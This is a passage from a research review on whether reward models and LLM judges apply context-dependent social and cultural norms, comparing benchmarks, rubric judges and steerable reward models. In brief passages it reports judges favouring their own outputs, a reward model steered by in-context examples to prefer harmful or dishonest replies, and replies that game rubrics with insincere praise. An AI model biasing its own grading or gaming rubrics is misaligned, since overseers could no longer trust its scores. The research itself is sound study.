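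CRISP's reward models use the ordinary design, with one score per reply and the Bradley-Terry loss. They differ from the general models mainly in their training data, so the scalar score did not cause the general models' failure to follow these norms. However, CRISP's training labels came from the same automatic evaluator that graded the first test, which gives its models an advantage there. Their lead on CultureForest is better evidence, but it is only about three points over random choice.

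When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the 4B Skywork model as the reward model, Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. The score rose slightly, to 57.6, when they used CRISP's 4B model instead. A fall that large may be partly due to something other than norms, such as the form of the answers, especially since the Skywork-trained policy improved on CRISP's own test.

### Cultural content and cultural labels

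General reward models encode a good deal of cultural knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark that covers ten cultures, each in its own language, and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language. In each of its 8,576 questions, the model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-235B, prompted as a judge, scored highest, at 76.5%. The best scalar reward model, a 27B Skywork model built on Gemma 2, scored 73.0%.

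That same Skywork model did worse than random choice on CultureForest. The difference is probably due to how the wrong answers were made. For CARB, the researchers gave a language model reference material that didn't match the question, so a wrong reply often contains a mistake that a well-read judge can spot. CARB also doesn't hold the replies fixed while changing the culture, so it measures knowledge of each culture more than sensitivity to a change of situation. The models did worst, and least consistently across cultures, on questions about values, where a reply is least likely to contain a clear factual error.

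Zhang and colleagues then tested what the scores depend on. They took 100 replies each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish from the questions on everyday knowledge and edited them in four ways. One edit changed the cultural content but kept the explicit label, so that a reply might still say "in Chinese culture" but describe the wrong custom. This edit should change the score a lot. The other three removed the label, switched the language of the reply or rephrased the reply, and should change the score much less. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so changes in the score can be attributed to the edits.

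The best models' scores changed a lot when the content changed and little when anything else did, while the weaker models showed the reverse pattern. Of the five scalar reward models tested, only the top one followed the content. The paper's summary that reward models rely mainly on surface features therefore applies to most of the models, but not the best. A weaker model might, for example, raise its score for advice to Sam's editor because the reply contains the words "as an editor," whatever the advice was.

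When the researchers trained copies of the same policy with 17 different reward models, the reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the resulting policies did on cultural tasks. Scores on a translated version of a general benchmark explained less than 10%.

### Facts buried in a profile

A relevant fact in a prompt can be hard to find among many others. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a user and asked which of two replies that user would prefer. Each description had about 200 statements on the user's values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, and four on preferred style, such as warm or concise. GPT-4o wrote replies that took opposite sides on questions like the importance of family, in 16 combinations of styles. Combining these replies with 288 user profiles gave 165,888 pairs.

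With the full profile, the best of six models picked the right reply about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, and with no profile it was 42%. The 99% is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it saw the relevant statements alone. But the full profile contains the same statements, and the models often failed to find them among 200 others. They would face the same task if a long message about Sam mentioned the magazine once, in passing.

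Without a profile, the models preferred secular replies to traditional ones, and most preferred long, formal and difficult prose. When one reply matched the user's values, the other matched the user's style, and the prompt didn't rank the two, the models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. They still favored style when the profile contained equal numbers of statements about each. Tone is easier to detect than a stance on religion. If Sam's friend likes warm messages, a reward model with this tendency might give a high score to any warm reply, including one that fails Sam as a friend.

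Responding to a person's profile is also different from responding to a norm. A reward model with a perfect score on this benchmark would stop averaging over different people, but it would still assume individual utility, because it would be predicting what each person likes. A norm can apply regardless of what someone likes. Sam's editor, for example, has duties that don't depend on whether the editor enjoys frankness.

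### When the labels in the context are reversed

People rarely write down 200 statements about themselves, so some reward models instead learn about a user from a few past comparisons in the prompt, each marked with the reply the user chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* swapped the labels on some of these comparisons without changing the replies, so that the prompt described a user with different tastes. It kept a swapped version only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other reply in the test pair. A model that was right before the swap should therefore have changed its answer every time, but on average it did so in 14.05% of cases.

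An instruction to pay attention to the labels raised the rate only slightly on one dataset, from 6.8% to 9.0%. On another it made the result worse, lowering the rate from 20.8% to 8.2%.

These models were tiny by current standards, with half a billion and one billion parameters, and hardly better than guessing on new examples, at 51% to 60% accuracy. Many of the answers that counted as right at first must therefore have been lucky guesses. On one of the datasets, the models reached at least 97% accuracy in training but only 52% to 53% in testing, which suggests they had memorised cues in the examples instead of learning what the labels meant. The result shows that a model can use a context without using the part that matters, but it is not a good estimate of how often a large reward model would fail.

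### Scores with the question removed

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme experiment, which removes the prompt. It used reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Having a reward model choose the best of 16 attempts per problem raised a language model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the reward model saw only the solutions and not the problem, accuracy was 66.1%.

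The scores changed more when Xu and colleagues attached the wrong problem to a solution or altered the numbers in it. The reward models apparently responded to conflicts between a problem and a solution, but otherwise scored the solution on its own. The researchers describe this as checking for consistency instead of understanding the problem.

Little of this applies directly to social judgement. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and the goal, so deleting the problem removes little information. But the reply "Tell Sam that the second half needs rewriting" doesn't show whether the editor or the friend asked. A reward model given only the replies would have to rank them in the same order for both. These models were also trained on solutions marked right or wrong, not on comparisons between pieces of advice.

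The likely cause does carry over. If the solution alone is enough to predict the label, training does not reward using the problem. Ordinary preference data may have the same effect, because in many pairs one reply is better written or more accurate and would be better for almost anyone who asked. A model trained on such pairs can get a low loss with scores close to the form a(x) + b(y), in which the prompt x never changes the ranking of the replies y.

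### Training on cases where the context decides

If that is the cause, the remedy is training data in which the replies alone can't predict the label. Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples, a mix of their reversal pairs and ordinary comparisons. With scenarios, accuracy on new prompts rose from 75% to 96%, and the accuracy gap between scenarios and criteria shrank from twelve points to two. GPT-4 Turbo had written both the training and the test examples, so some of this gain may come from learning patterns specific to that model. On a dataset by other researchers, in which the context is a system prompt, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. On general benchmarks without added context, the model did about as well as before.

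CRISP's reward models are a second example of the same remedy. Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, Think-as-Locals, in which a generative reward model writes the cultural criteria for a good reply before it compares the candidates. In effect, the model turns a scenario into criteria, the form of context that models handle best. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus if its criteria raised the probability of the correct verdict.

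This method raised a 7B Qwen model from 62.6% to 78.8% on three of CARB's cultures. Another reasoning method reached 75.5% with the same training data, so most of the gain came from the data or from reasoning in general, and about three points came from the method itself.

### Learning a standard from examples

Other repairs let a reward model pick up a new standard while it is in use. The small models that failed the label-swapping test improved greatly with a method that changes some of their weights for each user. For every past comparison, it updates a weight matrix W inside the network:

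$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k_c - k_r)^{\top}$$

Here k_c and k_r are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction that raises the score, and η is the step size. New replies score higher if they resemble the chosen reply and lower if they resemble the rejected one. Ordinary training on comparisons updates a reward head in much the same way, but this change applies to only one user.

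The researchers prove, for a simplified network, that reversing all the labels in a user's history exactly reverses the history's effect on the score gap between two new replies. This doesn't necessarily flip the preference, because the model may already favour one reply. If it favours the blunt reply by 0.5 without any history and a user's history adds 0.3, the gap is 0.8. Reversing the labels reduces the gap to 0.2, so the model still prefers the blunt reply. If the history adds 0.7 instead, reversing the labels changes the gap from 1.2 to −0.2, and the preference flips. In the researchers' tests, the preference flipped 77.81% of the time.

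Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, left the weights alone and instead trained a reward model to read examples in its prompt. During training, every comparison came with 1 to 16 others that illustrated the same standard. For each reply the model gives a score u and a confidence s. For a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, these define a spread of possible values for the probability that y_c wins, centred on

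$$\mu = \sigma\big(u(y_c) - u(y_r)\big)$$

and narrower when the confidence is high. The loss rewards the model for giving the chosen reply a high probability, but adds a penalty for moving away from a uniform spread, in which every probability is equally plausible. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. At the best setting they found, λ = 0.1, the ideal value of μ is 11/12, or about 0.92, after one example and 0.994 after 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such limit and would keep pushing the probability towards 1.

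With one example in the prompt, the new model scored 60.5% on RM-Bench. With 64 examples it scored 70.8%, slightly above an ordinary reward model trained on similar data. The same examples didn't help the ordinary reward models at all. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest reply, the new model preferred such replies in up to 89% of new pairs. On moral dilemmas, the researchers varied the share of examples with reversed preferences from 0% to 100%. With 64 examples, the share of the model's own preferences that reversed was within 8 percentage points of the share in the examples, on average.

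This flexibility looks useful for a personal assistant, but it fits poorly with the idea of a norm. Someone who understands friendship will be tactful with one friend and frank with another, depending on what each expects, but won't start deceiving people after seeing 64 examples of deceit. If examples can lead a reward model to any standard, it has no standard of its own, so the developer would need to decide which parts of a norm the examples may change.

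Examples may also contain too little information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified network cannot learn some new people's preferences from binary choices, even with unlimited examples. Suppose a person values frankness with strength θ, and the two replies in each comparison differ only in frankness. The person picks the franker reply with probability σ(θ), so their choices, counted as +1 for frank and −1 for tactful, average tanh(θ/2). This is 0.46 for θ = 1, 0.76 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 4. The network can only multiply the average by a fixed number. If that number gives the right estimate for θ = 1, the network estimates 1.65 when θ is 2 and 2.09 when θ is 4.

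Compressing strong preferences in this way can change the ranking. Suppose someone values frankness at 4, kindness at 2 and brevity at 1. They prefer a reply that is only frank, worth 4, to one that is kind and brief, worth 3. The network estimates 2.09 for the frank reply and 2.65 for the other, so it picks the wrong one. Adding the time people took to choose solves the problem, because people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The paper's introduction extends the impossibility to expressive networks in general, but the proof covers only a single layer with a linear form of attention. A deeper network could learn to undo the compression.

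### Weights for each community

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to modelling the customs of a group like Sam's writing forum. It predicts which of two comments would get more net votes in 45 Reddit communities. The model uses 19 attributes of a comment, of which nine concern manner, such as politeness, sarcasm and directness, and ten are basic values, such as tradition and achievement.

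The researchers had a large Llama model rewrite comments to show more or less of an attribute, such as formality, while keeping the meaning, and used these rewrites to teach a small model to recognise that attribute. The preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute, depending on the comment and its context. During training, they hid the attributes more and more often so that the finished model could work without them.

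The weights fit what one would expect of each community. Length matters most in a forum for historians, supportiveness in a forum for people with narcissistic parents, and directness and sarcasm in a forum where people ask to be insulted. A blunt reply could thus be welcome in one community and cruel in another, but context-free scoring would give it the same score in both. However, the attributes predict popularity only weakly. Among the historians, the correlation between a comment's length and its popularity was only 0.12.

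PrefPalette judged 84.9% of pairs correctly on average. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same kind of data scored 80.9%, and a version that was also given each comment's posting time scored 83.7%. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on the votes, scored 57.9%. It may still have learned the communities' norms, because votes also depend on timing and luck, and adding the posting time improved the ordinary model by almost three points. On comments from January 2023, after training on 2022 data, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% and the ordinary model's to 56.2%. Norms seldom change that quickly, so both models had probably learned a lot about passing topics as well as norms.

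### Whether needing repairs counts against pretraining

General reward models did worse than random choice on CultureForest, and describing a scenario did not work nearly as well as stating a criterion. Both results count against the claim that pretraining alone makes an ordinary reward model socially sensitive.

A more modest claim is that pretraining supplies the knowledge and a little suitable training teaches the model to use it. Hong and colleagues' work supports this. They started with models that had only been pretrained and trained them on an existing set of ordinary comparisons, mainly changing the loss and showing the comparisons in groups. The resulting models could use examples that ordinary reward models ignored. This suggests that ordinary training gives models no practice in using such context, even when they have the capacity for it.

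The need for local data on a community's own customs is weaker evidence against the pretraining view, because general text was unlikely to contain those customs.

CRISP's results are harder to interpret. Its 0.6B reward model did almost as well as the 4B one on the researchers' own test, although the smaller base model presumably knows less about 19 cultures. That would make sense if the labels supplied much of the knowledge. On CultureForest the 4B model had a clearer lead, which fits the view that much of the knowledge comes from the base model.

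To help settle this, a researcher could train a reward model on situations from 18 of the cultures and test it on the nineteenth. If the model chose well there, it must have learned to apply norms it already knew, since no label had taught it that culture's norms directly. Yuan and colleagues restricted their CultureForest test to cultures that appear in their training data, so their results don't settle the question. Researchers could test roles the same way, by training on labels about editors, teachers and doctors and testing on questions about friends.

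## Whether judges that reason in words escape the assumption

Some developers accept much of the case against scalar rewards but blame the scoring head. The head turns a hidden state into a number in one step, so it may not use what the network represents about editors and friends. A judge that reasons in language can write that the asker is Sam's editor, that an editor owes a writer a clear verdict, and that the blunt reply gives one. If this reasoning determines its answer, the judge is applying a norm for a role, whether or not the answer pleases anyone.

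Prompted judges have some advantage, since one beat the best scalar reward model on CARB, but the advantage isn't consistent. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two reward models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each with 27 billion parameters and 237,000 training examples. The generative model scored higher on RewardBench (86.0% against 81.7%), but the scalar model was better at predicting people's votes on Chatbot Arena (68.3% against 64.7%).

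### A judge with a written standard

The simplest design is a model judge with a written standard, which Anthropic built into training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The team wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they gave a language model a conversation, two replies marked A and B, and one principle chosen at random. One principle asked which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities the model assigned to A and B became the label.

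That principle describes a kind of person, and applying it requires knowing how such people behave. But during reinforcement learning, the reward was the score from an ordinary preference model, not from this judge. Bai and colleagues trained that model on 182,831 of the judge's verdicts and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

The preference model's input did not include the principle used to produce each label, so the principle became hidden context. This probably did little harm, because many of the 16 principles were similar, and Bai and colleagues found that mixing them made the scores more robust. If they had chosen at random between a principle for editors and a principle for friends, the preference model would have averaged over the two.

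When the judge reasoned before answering, it became almost certain of each verdict, and policies trained on those labels wrote more extreme replies. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41, so even an overwhelming reason could produce only a small preference.

Policies that trained for too long added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. These words might well be appropriate from a friend to someone in distress, but the policies added them largely regardless of the user's situation.

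*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the principle for judging replies an explicit input. Its generative reward model reads a principle P, a prompt Q and a set of replies, then reasons before giving each reply X a score S(P, Q, X). A customer service company can ask for brevity, and the developer of a research assistant can ask for detail, without retraining the model.

To test this ability, the researchers paired 50 principles with existing prompts and had ten language models write replies. Four model judges ranked the replies, and the researchers kept the 1,002 combined rankings that both human annotators accepted. Existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles. But the principles concern logic, content, structure, style and tone, so the test measures how well models follow instructions about writing more than what they know about roles. The same is true of the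 human-labelled test in *RLBFF* (2025), which covers faults such as repetition and awkward phrasing. Both tests also specify in advance which principle applies.

### Judges that write their own criteria

A generative reward model can make that decision itself. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, describe an earlier model, DeepSeek-GRM, that derives its own evaluation rules and writes a detailed critique. Given a message about Sam that mentions proofs due on Monday, such a model could work as follows:

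1. It infers that the asker is probably Sam's editor.
2. It writes criteria for editorial advice, such as telling Sam clearly what has to change.
3. It compares each reply with the criteria.
4. It gives the blunt reply 9 out of 10 and the tactful reply 3.

The first two steps use the base model's social knowledge directly, and a developer can read the result. The last step returns to a single number. In the model by Song and colleagues, the probability of writing critique c and then score s is

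$$p(c,s \mid x,y) = p(c \mid x,y)\,p(s \mid x,y,c)$$

The critique can differ each time the model judges the same reply, and the score can differ with it. Song and colleagues therefore average the Bradley-Terry formula over many attempts:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s - s')\big]$$

Suppose the prompt doesn't show who is asking, and half the critiques are written as if an editor were asking and half as if a friend were. The blunt reply gets 9 from the first half and 3 from the second, and the tactful reply gets the reverse. The formula then predicts an even split, so reasoning has not recovered the missing role. Because the model judges each reply separately, it may also critique the blunt reply as if for an editor and the tactful one as if for a friend, and give both a 9, though a reader could see this mistake in the critiques.

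Training doesn't necessarily teach a judge to write well-reasoned critiques. Song and colleagues sample several critiques, each with a score, for both the preferred and the rejected reply, then reward scores that rank the preferred reply higher. A critique based on a misunderstanding of friendship gets the same reward as a good one if both lead to the same score.

Liang and colleagues do reward critiques, but they give the bonus to those that most resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. They also replace human labels with the model's own verdicts, pooled over several attempts and earlier rounds of training. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning with human labels. This is a good result for general quality, but a judge that always favours tact would also look consistent, and this training would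 strengthen that preference.

Yu and colleagues object to letting a model choose the best principle for each prompt, because different principles can support different reasonable rankings of the same replies. This objection matters most when the prompt doesn't specify the role. A model that judges only by the editor's standard may give a coherent verdict that is useless to Sam's friend.

DeepSeek has nevertheless adopted such a design. For tasks whose results are hard to verify, the company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative one, using training data guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, diverse set of human labels because the model generalises through its own reasoning.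 The design assumes that the pretraining argument holds in practice, although the algorithm that trains the policy still needs a numerical reward for each reply.

Using one network as both writer and judge risks biased scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favour their own output even on criteria that a program can check. When a reply failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

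*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical test, found that seven of eight judges still favoured their own answers without the rubric and that the bias was no weaker, so the rubric neither causes nor eliminates it. When every candidate reply comes from the same policy, this bias can't favour one model over another, but the judge may share the policy's misconceptions about what friends owe each other.

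Checking criteria against results can help. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a small policy model wrote and applied criteria for each part of a task and succeeded 72.26% of the time, close to the 73.10% it reached with a much stronger outside judge. Training its criteria against verified outcomes raised its success rate to 74.84%. Advice about Sam has no outcome that a developer could observe and verify during training.

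### From a checklist to one number

A weighted checklist separates the choice of criteria from the grading. In the template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model reads the user's prompt and, without answering it, writes criteria with weights. A judge then reads the question, the reply and one criterion at a time, and answers yes, part or no. The reward is the weighted sum:

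$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,g_k(x,y)$$

Here g is the grade on criterion k, which could be 1 for yes, 0.5 for part and 0 for no, and w is the criterion's weight. An invented checklist for the advice about Sam's draft might look like this:

| Criterion | Blunt | Hedged | Tactful | Editor's weight | Friend's weight | Stranger's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the second half doesn't work | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
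| Praises something in the draft | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leaves room for Sam's own view | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the editor's weights, the blunt reply scores 0.70, the hedged one 0.55 and the tactful one 0.20. With the friend's weights, the tactful reply scores highest, at 0.65, and with the stranger's, the hedged reply does, at 0.75. The grades are the same in all three cases, so a judge could grade without knowing the role as long as the writer of the checklist knew it.

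Context also enters through the choice of criteria. A checklist for the editor could include whether Sam can act on the advice before the deadline, and leave out praise. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator can't apply a criterion missing from its rubric. If nobody writes down that the regulars on Sam's forum dislike hedging, no grade will reflect it. OpenRubrics, an earlier method covered in that paper's survey, generates criteria from preferred and rejected replies and keeps those that agree with the preference. Any averaging behind the original labels may therefore carry over into the criteria.

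A judge brings in further context when it grades against a vague criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's test for political bias, in which a judge has to flag replies that invalidate the user's viewpoint. The judge must settle on one reading of "invalidate", although people might reasonably disagree about borderline replies. The criterion "Leaves room for Sam's own view" is also vague, and a close friend and a stranger could read it differently.

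When the program adds the grades, it puts the replies back on a single scale. The friend's weights make a full grade for praise worth two and a half times a full grade for candour, even if a friend would say that the two can't be compared. Equal weights are no more neutral, because they give the hedged reply and the tactful reply 0.50 each and the blunt one 0.33, whoever is asking.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, asked what a judge should do when a rubric lists criteria but no weights. Let x now stand for the differences between two replies' grades, and W for all the weightings that the rubric allows. Under their rule, the first reply wins only if it comes out ahead under every allowed weighting:

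$$\min_{w \in W} \; w^{\top}x > 0$$

The blunt reply differs from the tactful one by 1, −1 and −0.5. The weighted total is 0.5 with the editor's weights and −0.45 with the friend's. If the rubric allows both sets of weights, it doesn't determine a winner. A judge that picks one anyway has added a value of its own, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion".

They tested for this by giving judges exact results on five criteria, so the judges didn't have to assess the replies themselves. The instructions allowed a judge to name a winner only if one reply was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and prohibited weights and majority votes. Six open models with reasoning absent or switched off handled every clear case correctly. When the criteria conflicted, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. After the researchers swapped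 the order of the replies, the winner stayed the same in 577 verdicts, and it was always the reply that had won more criteria.

Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements, which is good evidence that reasoning helps a judge apply a clear rule to clean inputs. It helped less with real text. When GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, read full replies and had no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. In a small set of 45 conflicts from human ratings, it named a winner in 16, even though the rule required it to withhold one.

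### When the standard conflicts with the judge's leanings

A written norm matters most when the judge would otherwise decide differently. For example, if a forum's rules call for blunt criticism, a judge that favors politeness has to set that preference aside.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria from HealthBench without changing the conversation or the reply. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of replies from one language model and 32.2% from another. They also kept the criterion fixed and compared a reply written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

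The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues argue that the problem isn't a lack of capacity, but they tested no larger judge. The second result suggests that Qwen2.5-7B was bad at judging in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger models.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen judges, including much stronger ones. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type. The judge should now have accepted candidates that matched the wrong answer and rejected those that gave the true one. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was random:

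| Judge | With the original reference | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and the worst errors were rejections of candidates that matched the new reference. When the judge believed the replacement answer, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the procedure, but often failed to when it conflicted with their beliefs. Larger models weren't reliably better, and asking a judge to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3 did much better, which suggests that training a model to reason helps more than prompting it to.

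These references were false statements about science, so a judge had some reason to reject them. A forum's preference for blunt criticism isn't false, and a capable judge may accept it more readily. But a norm can be vaguer than a reference answer, and a judge that leans towards politeness could interpret a vague norm in a way that favours polite responses.

A judge's score depends partly on what high and low numbers usually mean, as well as on the rubric's descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept each level's description, so that a low number could mean a good reply. It then converted the scores back to the original scale and compared the changes with those from running the same judge twice. No judge was fully immune to the reversal across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

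Developers can train judges to follow rubrics more closely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes having several leading models grade each criterion independently, then rewarding a smaller judge for matching the median grade. This should reduce careless errors. But for a criterion such as tact, the median grade becomes the right answer, including any bias the leading models share.

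### Separate scores and side-by-side verdicts

Seeing two replies together helps a judge with norms like the one about the last apple only if those replies are the person's real options. Comparing every pair among 16 replies also takes 120 judgements, while scoring each reply separately takes 16. A judge can instead score the whole set at once, but Song and colleagues note that a reply's score can then shift when the other replies change.

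Comparing two replies side by side and scoring each separately often lead to different preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added features that a judge tends to like but that don't make a reply better. This flipped about 35% of side-by-side preferences, compared with 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. If a judge likes confident prose, for example, a side-by-side comparison may draw its attention to the difference in confidence between two pieces of advice about Sam.

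In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored competing replies almost equally on a 10-point scale, with an average gap of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither judge scored one set of replies significantly higher than the other. Both still picked winners when they saw the replies together, and many of those verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A forced choice can turn a near-tie into a preference. Liang and colleagues' judge can give only two verdicts, so it can't report that neither the blunt nor the tactful reply is better.

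Separate scoring is therefore less prone to this kind of bias, although some of its stability may come from being too coarse to register small differences that matter. It also doesn't remove bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases, including ones related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

### Who supplies the context

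A critic can object that none of these designs identifies the right norm. In the checklist for Sam's draft, the blunt reply wins for the editor because somebody gave candour a weight of 0.7. Whoever writes the standard supplies the context, and the judge only applies the standard. Bai and colleagues admit that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc, and say that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop such principles and adapt them to where and how people will use the model.

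The objection is strongest against fixed principles. It is weaker against models that write their own criteria, since these can identify someone as an editor and use information about what editors do. But a developer then has to rely on the model's choice of norm, which may reflect stereotypes or leanings.

Bai and colleagues reply that developers always choose principles, even if they leave them implicit. Ordinary RLHF uses tens of thousands of labels whose combined effect nobody can summarise, even when a company publishes them. People can read a short list of principles and argue about it. For example, a friend of Sam's who thinks that candour deserves more than 0.2 can point to the number and say why, but couldn't do that with the thousands of weights in a reward head.

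This is a good reply, provided that the verdicts follow from the text. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a rubric as a measuring instrument. Its tests include whether giving the rubric to a judge improves its predictions of human preferences, and whether someone who has read the rubric can write replies that score well but defeat its purpose. For example, opening with "Lovely first page!" would earn full marks for praise on Sam's checklist, however insincere it sounded.

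People who agree on a checklist can also disagree on the grades. Pan and colleagues took a dataset in which people had rated replies on several criteria and applied one fixed rule to each rater's own grades. The results contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of other raters' grades instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. So a checklist may settle how much candour and kindness should count, but not whose sense of kindness the judge should apply.

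Written weights do let a developer measure how often each added assumption leads to verdicts that contradict human raters. On a second dataset, Pan and colleagues first decided only the pairs in which one reply was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Adding stated limits on the weights let them decide another 2.5% of all pairs. These extra verdicts contradicted the raters 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the first verdicts.
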